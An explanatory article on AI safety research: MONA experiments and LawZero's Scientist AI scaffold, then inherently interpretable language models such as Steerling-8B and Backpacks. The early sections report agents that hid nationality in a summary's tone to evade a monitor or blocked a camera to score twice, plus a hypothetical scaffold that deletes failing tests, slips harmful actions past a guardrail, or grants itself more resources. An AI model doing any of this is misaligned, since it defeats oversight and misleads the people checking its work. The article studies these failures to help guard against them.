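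In the second experiment, the same model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of its summary. The model described identical finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and the monitor almost never flagged this. MONA scored lower, at about the best level possible without using nationality. Switching the nationalities sharply reduced the ordinary model's score but barely changed MONA's.

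In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original experiment's published data and adds a test in which a trained classifier replaced the perfect overseer.

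| Training method | Did the task as intended | Blocked the camera and scored twice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA, perfect overseer | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| MONA, best trained overseer | 11.9% | 0.0% |

The last row is not a fair estimate of how much capability is lost by using a trained overseer, because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The agent mostly failed to do anything useful, so it also had little opportunity to discover the cheat.

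Farquhar and colleagues varied the training horizon, the number of future steps considered in training. A longer horizon made cheating more common. When they added noise to the overseer's judgements, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. Developers with a poor overseer must therefore give up some capability or accept more risk of cheating. However, even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without cheating.

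Across the three experiments, agents trained with MONA earned less reward but lost little or none of the performance the designers wanted. That is encouraging, but Farquhar and colleagues chose these environments because ordinary training would lead agents to exploit flaws in the reward. The loss of performance should be larger where the reward is accurate and the best strategy surprises people. Their example is AlphaGo's "Move 37", which looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so an agent trained with MONA would have had difficulty learning it.

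The overseer does not set a hard limit on the agent's performance. If $r^A$ equals the reward an expert would collect after the action, MONA's agent does at least as well as the expert in every situation, because it can pick the best immediate action each time. If $r^A$ reflects perfect foresight, the agent matches the best possible agent. Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, because they judged that developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking.

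Using real outcomes to improve the overseer's judgement would undo the protection. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers scored each summary by how well a frozen copy of a model made the decision after reading it. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the right answer, and nationality affected the decisions again.

MONA is also a weaker restriction than consequence invariance. It still rewards immediate effects, including a favourable impression on the overseer, and it doesn't remove goals that a model picked up in pretraining. It also can't prevent cheating within a single step, such as hard-coding the expected test answers.

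### Building an agent from a predictor

LawZero's longer-term plan would restore much more agency than MONA removes. Bengio admitted to 80,000 Hours that he had put too much emphasis on the non-agentic predictor, when what the world is demanding is agents. He now wants to build an agent by asking the predictor how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. In its simplest form, a scaffold would choose

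$$a^* = \arg\max_a\, Q(\text{goal and safety} \mid x, \mathrm{do}(a))$$

and carry out $a^*$ if the guardrail permits it. Here $Q$ is the predictor's estimate, $x$ is the situation, and $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means taking action $a$.

Some of the familiar problems return as soon as the scaffold starts maximising. Suppose a programmer gives it the goal "all tests pass". The predictor's honest estimates are that repairing the code has a 70 percent chance of achieving this and deleting the failing test has a 99 percent chance, so the scaffold deletes the test. The cheating comes from the stated goal and the search for the action most likely to achieve it, not from training the predictor to cheat.

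The honest predictor still makes this easier to fix. If the scaffold queries the probability that the bug will be gone, the same predictor should return a value close to zero for deletion. The goal is also one line of text, which people can easily change.

Searching through many actions creates a harder problem, because the search can find harmful actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. Suppose the guardrail approves 1 percent of harmful actions, with each error independent of the others. If the scaffold evaluates a thousand harmful actions, about ten get through, and it will carry out one of them if that action scores best on the user's goal. Independence between errors supports LawZero's safety argument for the predictor, but it offers little protection here because one wrongly approved action is enough to cause harm.

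Bengio suggests training one network to propose actions, estimate their harm, and avoid actions where its harm estimates are uncertain. The network would also report a confidence interval, and the scaffold could reject any action whose risk the network can't estimate well. He says the same mathematics extends to this agent, but the published proof covers only the predictor.

The part that proposes actions deserves as much attention as the predictor. No program can list every possible email or piece of code, so a trained model has to suggest a few. If developers train that model by rewarding success in the world, they bring back the pressure towards hidden goals that the design was meant to remove. Bengio wants to train it on recorded experience instead. He compares this to model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how the world works and then uses that knowledge to choose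 actions.

Even without hidden goals, the search can produce plans that increase the system's own power. *Tools want to become agents* argues that an AI asked for the best plan within its owner's resources should count itself among those resources, perhaps as the most useful. A scaffold that only maximises the chance of success might therefore give the system more computing power or wider permissions, unless the safety goal or the guardrail rules this out.

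So the system as a whole regains the agency that was removed. The design still has an advantage if the goals stay in the scaffold, where people can inspect them, and if training does not reward the network for results.

### Whether it could compete

Bengio expects a Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same data and compute, because it would reason in explicit steps that have to support the conclusion and its knowledge of causes would help in unfamiliar situations. He does not expect training to cost significantly more, since LawZero can use standard transformers and training methods and change only the data format and the objective. A company that trained a separate, equally capable Scientist AI to monitor its main model would roughly double its training compute, though he thinks a specialised guardrail could be smaller.

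Those answers are mostly about training, but running the system could also take a lot of compute. Suppose an agent considers 50 actions at each of 20 steps, and each action needs one estimate of success and two of harm. That is 3,000 queries to the predictor, not counting any repeated sampling by the explainer. An ordinary agent would generate only 20 actions, one per step, with some reasoning before each. A good proposal model could reduce the number of candidates, but then more of the agent's ability would depend on that model.

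The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted the claim of higher capability because companies would presumably be investing in the approach if it were true. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. The mathematics has been public since July 2026, so only the second explanation still applies. In his summary, Wiblin also reports the criticism that frontier models are advancing so quickly and cost so much to match that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

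There is no known comparison of a Scientist AI with an ordinary model at equal compute. LawZero has only planned one, and Be Giant reported in November 2026 that the system was still being built. The claim that the design would lose no capability, or gain some, is therefore a prediction.

The comparison will be difficult to run well. The two models' losses are not directly comparable, because one concerns tokens and the other the truth of statements. On benchmarks, LawZero has found that most models with public weights lose points after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had tuned them too closely to the tests. If LawZero fine-tunes such a model on contextualized data and its score falls, the new objective may not be the cause. A useful control would be a second copy of the model, fine-tuned for just as long on ordinary text.

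## What it means for a model to be interpretable by design

LawZero's design would keep an agent's goals in human-readable code, but the predictor would still be a neural network that people can't read. Other researchers try to make the network itself readable. Most interpretability work is post-hoc, meaning it explains a finished model. Developers build and train an inherently interpretable model to compute through the same variables that are used to explain it, which makes the explanations valid.

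### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, turn this idea into a definition that researchers can test. They start by splitting the logit of an output token $y$ into contributions:

$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and $\rho(y)$ is the remainder that no concept explains. Suppose a model is completing a match report and gives the token "goal" a logit of 5. The explanation attributes 3 to the concept "football" and 1 to "live commentary", which leaves a remainder of 1. For this kind of explanation, a model is inherently interpretable if it meets five conditions.

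| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The model computes its output from the named variables | "Football" is one of the terms the model adds up to score "goal" |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of changing a variable | Switching "football" off lowers the logit from 5 to 2 |
| Validity | Training prepared the model for the change | The model often met text with "football" at zero |
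| Interpretation | The label accurately describes what the variable encodes | "Football" carries information about football and nothing else |
| Coverage | The named variables account for a minimum share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | The two concepts account for 4 of the 5 points |

The logit change that the explanation predicts, $\hat\Delta\ell_y$, agrees with the actual change, $\Delta\ell_y$, if the two differ by at most a tolerance $\xi$.

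Validity also matters for explanations in terms of input words. To find out how much a word mattered, a researcher replaces it with something that stands for a missing word and measures the change in the output. If the replacement never appeared in training, the change may only show how the model reacts to unfamiliar input. Training the model on text with some words masked gives it a familiar way to represent a missing word.

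Madsen and colleagues deliberately limit the definition to the kinds of explanation that a model's designers specify, and they do not claim that people can understand the whole model. In their Steerling-8B, the concepts come after the transformer's layers, so a reader can see that the concept "football" raised the score of "goal" but not how the earlier layers recognised football.

### Why explanations added later can fail

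A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states to detect a property, such as whether a text is about a woman. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Suppose a state has two numbers, one for topic and one for gender, and a token's output weights are $(2, 0)$. Gender then has no effect on that token's logit, but a probe can still detect it perfectly. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes were accurate even on randomised representations.

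Researchers can erase the information a probe finds and see whether the model's output changes, which catches some false discoveries. A probe can also be useful without explaining anything. Barez and colleagues report that probes have outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting known concepts, and that researchers use probes to find signs of refusal and planted backdoors.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

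$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a feature's direction, $z_i$ is its strength, and $b$ is a constant. For any given input, most strengths are zero. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct a finished model's states, then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it. This training does not ensure that the features are the units the model computes with.

The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same model and data with different random starting weights. They matched each feature with its closest counterpart in another run and counted the pair as shared if the two pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). For an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent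 were shared. Many of the unshared features were still meaningful. In a smaller model, one run had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest match in another run responded to fragments of longer words.

Later work makes this instability look less damaging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the older model GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs on average. However, their dictionaries had only 16,384 features, and Paulo and Belrose had found that smaller dictionaries overlap more. The features that almost never reappeared mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments. Removing them harmed GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

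The unstable features also covered much the same region of the model's internal space in every run, though each run divided that region differently. An autoencoder can therefore describe a region fairly reliably even when the individual features it finds there are unreliable. This is a problem for anyone who wants to monitor a single feature, such as one labelled "deception".

Madsen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by fixing the list of concepts before training, so every run has the same labels. Models from two runs could still rely on those concepts to different degrees when they make the same prediction.

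### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) made an influential case for inherently interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, before large language models were widespread. She argued that a separate explanation of a model has to be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one could replace the model. If an explanation matches the model in 90 percent of cases, users can't tell whether a given case is among the other 10 percent.

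Even an explanation that matches every prediction can give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example was COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, then claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin pointed out that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so the approximation could have matched the scores without matching how COMPAS calculated them.

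Rudin also called it a myth that interpretable models have to be less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a machine-learned list of three rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The shorter model also leaves less room for data-entry errors. If a clerk has a 1 percent chance of mistyping each of 130 factors, 73 percent of forms will contain at least one error.

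Simple models can do so well partly because many different models often fit a dataset about equally well. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) explains that a large Rashomon set is more likely to include an interpretable model. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin adds that noise helps, because the data can't support a very complicated model when outcomes are uncertain.

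The obvious reply is that language differs from tabular data. A court's spreadsheet has a modest number of columns, each with a clear meaning, while a word's meaning depends on the words around it, in far too many combinations to list. Text is noisy too, since nobody can predict every next word, but loss keeps falling as models grow, so the data evidently do support the extra complexity.

Rudin largely agrees. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website, she lists language generation among the fields that benefit from very complex models. In August 2026, she told AIhub that researchers have no idea yet how to make large language models interpretable, because they don't know what interpretability would mean for such models. The five conditions, published the same month, are one proposal for what it could mean.

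Her argument about unfaithful explanations applies to language models as much as to courtroom software, but her evidence that models can be interpretable without losing capability does not extend to language models. Researchers therefore have to measure any loss of capability for each design.

### A linear model with a million inputs

Suppose a model's inputs are counts of how often each of a million words and phrases appears in a document. The model scores the document by multiplying each count by a fixed weight and adding up the results, so changing a count by one changes the score by exactly its weight. The labels are accurate, and there is no remainder. The model seems to meet all five conditions, yet nobody could keep a million weights in mind. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can handle only about five to nine things at once.

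The model is easier to read for some documents than for others. In a short email, only a few hundred counts are above zero, and ten of them might account for most of the score. If a million inputs contributed equally, the top ten would account for 0.001 percent of the score. The definition would be more useful with a sixth condition that limits how many variables a person has to read to account for most of a prediction. A language model with tens of thousands of labelled concepts needs such a limit just as much.

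Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem. Suppose "New York" and "York" have weights of 50 and −49, and nearly every document that mentions "York" means New York. Each mention then adds about 1 to the score. An explanation that credits "New York" with 50 correctly predicts the effect of changing that count alone, but in real documents the two counts almost always change together. The explanation therefore satisfies agreement but arguably fails validity.

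### A "sports" concept that carries gender

Concept leakage occurs when a variable carries information that its label leaves out. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Suppose it takes the value 0.9 for articles about men's sport and 0.8 for articles about women's sport. If each unit of "sports" lowers the logit of "she" by 20, the difference of 0.1 makes the odds of "she" about seven times lower in the articles about men's sport.

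The explanation still correctly predicts the effect of changing the variable, so nativeness, agreement and validity can all hold. But interpretation fails, because a reader would think the model was responding only to sport. A careful reader might get suspicious here, since a "sports" concept shouldn't have a large effect on pronouns. Small amounts of leakage across hundreds of concepts would be much harder to notice.

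Leakage was first studied in concept bottleneck models, which predict a set of concepts and then base their answer on those concepts. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) traced it to "soft" concepts, which can take any value on a scale instead of only yes or no. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage between concepts as

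$$I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The model's value for concept $i$ is $\hat{C}_i$, while $C_i$ and $C_j$ are the true labels of two concepts. Consider only sports articles, half of them about women. The true label "sports" is always yes, so it reveals nothing about gender. The model's value reveals gender completely, which is 0.69 nats of information. "Task leakage" has the same definition, except that the correct answer to the model's task takes the place of $C_j$.

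Leakage does not lower accuracy, so ordinary tests can miss it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that predicts "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". It tests for leakage by training one classifier on the true labels of the concepts least related to the answer, and another on the model's values for the same concepts. If the second classifier does much better, the model's values contain hidden information.

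Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is useful, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. A model recognising reptiles without a concept for "scales" can either leak information about scales or be less accurate. Espinosa Zarlenga would accept leakage as long as the model still responds properly when an expert corrects its concepts, and suggests training models to answer well when all their concepts are set to their true values.

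This is a reasonable compromise for classifying animals, but it is risky when people are reading a model to find out whether it is dangerous, since the missing concept could be the one they most need to know about. Sending unlabelled information through an explicit remainder is safer than hiding it inside "sports", because coverage then measures how much of the prediction people can't read.

### Five design principles

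Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, sort interpretable designs by five principles:

- Functional transparency builds a model from operations with a clear mathematical meaning.
- Concept alignment ties internal variables to ideas that people recognise, as Steerling-8B does.
- Representational decomposability keeps different kinds of information in separate parts of the model's state.
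- Explicit modularization divides the model into specialised modules and selects which ones to use.
- Latent sparsity induction trains a mostly standard network to use few connections or neurons at a time. Weight-sparse transformers are the most thorough example.

Their survey counts a design as intrinsically interpretable if changing its readable parts directly changes the output. This criterion requires little more than nativeness, so a design can meet it without accurate labels or high coverage.

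### Neurons that compete

Softmax linear units (SoLU), which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, change only the function that a transformer's neurons apply. If $u$ is the list of inputs to a layer's neurons, their outputs are

$$\sigma(u) = u \odot \mathrm{softmax}(u)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. For example, inputs of 4, 1 and 1 become outputs of about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05. The strongest neuron suppresses the others, which encourages each neuron to specialise in one concept.

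*Softmax Linear Units* (2022) reported that the share of neurons with an easily recognisable meaning rose from 35 to 60 percent in some models, with almost no loss of performance. But maintaining performance depended on adding a further layer normalisation, which rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. Barez and colleagues explain that the neurons suppressed by the design still hold many mixed concepts at low strength, and that normalisation can amplify them again, so the network recovers its performance partly by undoing the constraint. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, as weight-sparse training later did.

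### Layers that people can analyse from their weights

With most activation functions, the effect of a weight depends on which neurons a particular text activates, so researchers have to run the model on many texts to learn what a layer does. A bilinear layer uses multiplication instead. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gives the formula as

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx)$$

where $W$ and $V$ are tables of weights. Every output is then a weighted sum of products of two inputs, and researchers can calculate the weight of each product without running the model at all. For example, if one unit has the weights $(1, 1)$ in $W$ and $(1, -1)$ in $V$, its output is

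$$(x_1 + x_2)(x_1 - x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$$

The unit's output rises with the size of $x_1$ and falls with the size of $x_2$. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) used eigendecomposition, a standard technique, to find such directions in larger layers. They found that a few interpretable directions could describe much of what a layer does in image classifiers and language models.

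Using bilinear layers seems to reduce capability only slightly. Pearce and colleagues describe performance as competitive. In an earlier comparison, Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), a model with bilinear layers reached a loss of 1.648 on a fill-in-the-blank task, compared with 1.677 with the older ReLU function and 1.636 with SwiGLU, which many language models now use.

The gain in readability is limited too, because it applies to one layer at a time. Stacking two layers gives products of up to four inputs, and stacking ten gives products of up to 1,024. Researchers also have to analyse attention separately. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms et al., 2025) has since extended the method to stacks of such layers, but not to a large language model.

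### Words with several senses

A Backpack model gives each word in its vocabulary a fixed set of "sense vectors", usually 16, and predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the senses of the words so far. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, write the sum as

$$o_i = \sum_{j}\sum_{\ell} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

where $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of the word at position $j$, and $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ is its weight in this context. The logits depend linearly on $o_i$, so each sense's contribution to them is exact. One sense of "science" promotes words such as "fiction", another promotes "replication", and a third promotes "settled". Editing a sense changes the model's behaviour wherever the word appears. After the researchers edited "MacBook" to associate it with HP instead of Apple, the model wrote about HP's MacBook.

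In 2023, a model that was interpretable by design seemed to need to be somewhat larger to perform as well as an ordinary one. A Backpack with 170 million weights had a perplexity of 20.1, about the same as the 20.2 of a transformer with 124 million. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The Backpack did better on a test of long-range context but worse on a test of grammar, scoring 76.3 percent to the transformer's 81.9.

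*Differential Backpack Language Models* (Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues, November 2026) compared Backpacks with transformers of equal size. At about 70 million parameters, the original Backpack had a perplexity of 24.60 and the transformer had 21.09, a gap of 0.15 nats. Allowing the Backpack's weights $\alpha$ to be negative lets context oppose a sense instead of ignoring it. In a text about finance, for example, the weight on the river sense of "bank" fell to −0.50. Negative weights reduced the gap to 0.11 nats at this size, and from 0.13 to 0.10 at 350 million parameters.

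The readable sum causes little of the remaining gap. When Skianis and colleagues added a non-linear layer after it, perplexity improved by only 0.43 points, and the explanations no longer matched the model's logits. Most of the gap comes from using weights to store senses instead of adding more transformer layers. An ordinary transformer with as many layers as the one inside the Backpack had a perplexity of 23.38, almost the same as the improved Backpack's 23.52.

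That is encouraging for other designs with a readable final step. But an ordinary transformer still calculates the weights $\alpha$, so a reader can see that the model relied on the financial sense of "bank" but not how it arrived at that weighting. The design guarantees that the readable step matches what the model computes, but the senses have no labels until someone studies them.

### Specialised experts

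In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Developers use this design mainly to save compute, and usually train the router to spread the work evenly, so the experts don't necessarily correspond to recognisable subjects. Developers can make the experts easier to interpret by using so many that each can specialise narrowly.

Park and colleagues (2025) did this in *Monet*, with 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many separate networks would take far too many weights, so they built each expert by pairing one of 512 first halves with one of 512 second halves. They reported performance competitive with ordinary models of the same total size. Switching off the experts for a subject reduced the model's knowledge of it.

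Gao, Meng and colleagues warn that having so many experts makes training more sensitive to routing, and some experts may go almost unused. The explanations are also weaker than a Backpack's. After training, people label an expert by looking at the tokens it receives, and its effect passes through later layers, so no simple sum predicts the effect of switching it off.

### Transformers that become programs

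*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes a way to train transformers that a computer can convert into readable Python code. Each part of the model reads a few named variables and writes its result to a new one, so the variables stay separate. Attention must pick a single position by a definite rule instead of blending many. For example, a model could reverse a word using a rule that each position copies the letter at the same distance from the other end. The model's choices start as weighted blends of the options, which training can adjust gradually, and become definite by the end.

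The resulting program does exactly what the network does, so it is an exact explanation of the model. However, this design limits what the network can learn. The models did well on short versions of tasks such as sorting and on some small language tasks, but fell further behind ordinary transformers as the inputs got longer. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (2025) later tried to narrow this gap with a more flexible form of attention, again on small tasks.

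Converting a network into code does not guarantee that people can understand it. Without mixing, a model of general language would need a huge number of variables and rules. The program would be exact, but it could be as hard to understand as a million weights.

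## Language models that predict through labelled concepts

Some transformers can be converted exactly into programs, but those programs can be too long to understand. Concept bottleneck models instead make predictions from concepts that people already recognise. Koh and colleagues introduced them in 2020 for classification. To grade arthritis from a knee X-ray, for example, one part of the model estimates features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another part calculates the grade from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that estimate and see how the grade changes.

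A strict bottleneck often lowers accuracy because, as Gao, Meng and colleagues explain, it discards useful information that its labelled concepts don't cover. Later designs let some of that information through. Hybrid models add an unlabelled side channel, and concept embedding models represent each concept with several numbers instead of one. In 2025, CB-LLM brought the hybrid approach to language models and used adversarial training to remove information about the labelled concepts from the side channel. However, its concept lists were short, with categories such as world, sport, business and technology for news articles.

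Steerling-8B is a language model with 33,732 labelled concepts. Guide Labs built it and released the weights in February 2026 with the announcement *Steerling-8B* (2026). In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) described it as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design.

### Building the list of concepts

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts broad enough for pretraining, so they built one, called Atlas. They used a 24-billion-weight language model from Mistral to tag 44 million passages with words and short phrases describing their subject, purpose and tone. A passage about Pokémon, for instance, got the tags "shiny-mechanics" and "how-to". This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

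Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters. The researchers discarded about 17,000 that the Mistral model rated as incoherent, and the same model named the rest. Merging near-duplicates left about 33,600 concepts for subject matter. The researchers then added roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to alignment.

The list reflects what is common in the training text. Science accounts for 38 percent of the concepts, technology and social sciences for 15 percent each, and medicine for 8 percent. Only eight labels concern alignment, which is very few for monitoring dangerous behaviour, although some of the subject concepts may help.

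A smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, then learned to assign the labels and applied them to the whole training corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens. At two operations per weight for each token, labelling the corpus took about $1.8 \times 10^{21}$ operations, only about 2 percent of the compute used to train Steerling-8B, and other models can reuse the labels. The fixed list of concepts is a bigger limitation than the compute, because the researchers had to choose it before training and any concept they left out has no label.

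The labels are also rough. The Mistral model rated them on unseen passages from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text), and they averaged 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present". Each label covers a whole passage without marking which words express the concept, and a passage may contain a concept without having its label.

### Splitting a score into concepts

Steerling-8B's concept module sits on top of a 32-layer diffusion language model, a transformer that learns by filling in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. The model writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. Each block starts fully masked, and the model fills it in step by step before moving on to the next.

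The concept module takes the final state, $h$, and estimates an activation between 0 and 1 for each labelled concept. It does the same for 101,196 unlabelled concepts, whose meanings the model develops during training. Each concept has its own vector, which the module multiplies by the activation. The state then splits into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

Here $\hat{k}$ is the sum over labelled concepts, $\hat{u}$ is the sum over unlabelled ones, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder. A token's logit is a weighted sum of the entries in the state, so it splits in the same way:

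$$\ell_y = a_y + b_y + r_y$$

The three terms are the contributions of the labelled concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the remainder. Each is a weighted sum computed from that part alone, for example $a_y = \hat{k}^\top W_y$.

Suppose a model is completing a match report and its state has only two numbers, $(3, 2)$. The token "goal" has output weights $(1, 1)$, and "speech" has $(0, 2)$.

| Part of the state | Vector | Contribution to "goal" | Contribution to "speech" |
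|---|---|---|---|
| "Football", activation 0.8 | 0.8 × (2.5, 0) = (2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| "Live commentary", activation 0.5 | 0.5 × (0, 2) = (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| An unlabelled concept | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 5 | 4 |

If these are the only two candidates, "goal" has a probability of 73 percent. Setting "football" to zero lowers the logit of "goal" from 5 to 3, exactly as expected from the table, and its probability falls to 27 percent.

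This edit only works if the remainder keeps its old value. The remainder is whatever the concepts leave over, so recalculating it after the edit would add the missing $(2, 0)$ back and return the logit to 5. Because the remainder is defined this way, the split would be exact even if the concept vectors were random. Without an edit, the module's output is identical to its input, so the module isn't really a bottleneck in the finished model.

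*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, December 2025) described an earlier design with no remainder, in which every prediction had to pass through the concepts. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights that way, it predicted text clearly worse, and they decided to keep the remainder. On HellaSwag, a four-option test of choosing a plausible continuation, the model scored about 31 percent, compared with 36 percent for the version with a remainder. Guessing gives 25 percent, so removing the remainder lost nearly half of the gain over chance.

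### Making the concepts matter

The algebra works for any set of vectors, so the training has to make the concepts meaningful. Steerling-8B's training adds three losses to the usual text-prediction loss.

The concept loss compares the activations with the labels. As each label covers a whole passage, the training code first combines the activations at its masked tokens:

$$k_c^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

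where $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at token $t$. If "football" has an activation of 0.5 at each of three tokens, the passage contains football with a probability of 0.875. The model can therefore satisfy the label by recognising football at just one token.

The reconstruction loss trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce what the labelled ones leave out, which shrinks the remainder. The independence loss penalises correlation between the labelled and unlabelled parts, so that the unlabelled concepts don't duplicate the labelled ones.

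Training also sometimes replaces the model's concept estimates with the correct labels. This discourages leakage, because any extra information encoded in an activation is lost when the activation is overwritten. Random dropout of the remainder stops the model from depending on it too much. After pretraining, the researchers limited each position to 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts, so the explanation for one token has at most 160 terms plus the remainder, which is still a lot to read.

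To measure how much of a prediction goes through the concepts, Madsen and colleagues calculate

$$\text{concept contribution} = \frac{|a_y| + |b_y|}{|a_y| + |b_y| + |r_y|}$$

Here $a_y$ and $b_y$ are again the contributions of the labelled and unlabelled concepts, and $r_y$ is the contribution of the remainder. In the match report, the ratio for "goal" is $(3 + 1)/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.8$. Steerling-8B averages 0.876 on held-out text.

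That figure is easy to misread because it includes the unlabelled concepts. In the match report, the labelled concepts provide only 60 percent of the score. The figure also uses absolute values, so it can be high even when the concepts' contributions largely cancel out. If the labelled part contributes 10, the unlabelled part −9 and the remainder 1, the concept contribution is 0.95, but the remainder supplies half of the final logit of 2.

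Researchers can study the unlabelled concepts after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports concepts for British spelling, "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode characters. These descriptions come from post-hoc interpretation, so they have the same weakness as labels for sparse autoencoder features, although Steerling-8B does compute with the concepts.

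Guide Labs also removed the remainder from the finished model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is consistent with the poor results from training without a remainder, because the remainder may help the model learn even if the finished model doesn't need it much. Dropout had also prepared the model to work with less of it.

The model can also explain an output by estimating which words in the prompt mattered or by retrieving similar passages from the training data. According to the release announcement, those passages drove the output, but Madsen and colleagues claim only that the model represents them similarly.

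### Whether the cost stays small as models grow

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models: ordinary next-token transformers, diffusion models, and versions of both with the concept module. They ran IsoFLOP comparisons at four compute budgets per family and fitted two power laws to the best result at each budget:

$$P^* \propto C^{\alpha_P}, \qquad \mathcal{L}^* \propto C^{\alpha_L}$$

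Here $C$ is compute, $P^*$ is the best model size and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest loss. A separate fit estimated the loss floor, the value that loss would approach with unlimited weights and data. The brackets give 90 percent intervals.

| Family | Model size exponent $\alpha_P$ | Loss exponent $\alpha_L$ | Loss floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
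| Next-token with concepts | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 0.686 | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Ten times the compute reduces the loss of the next-token models by about 13 percent without concepts and 15 percent with them. For diffusion models, the reductions are 11 and 15 percent. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability adds a small, fixed offset instead of a penalty that grows with scale.

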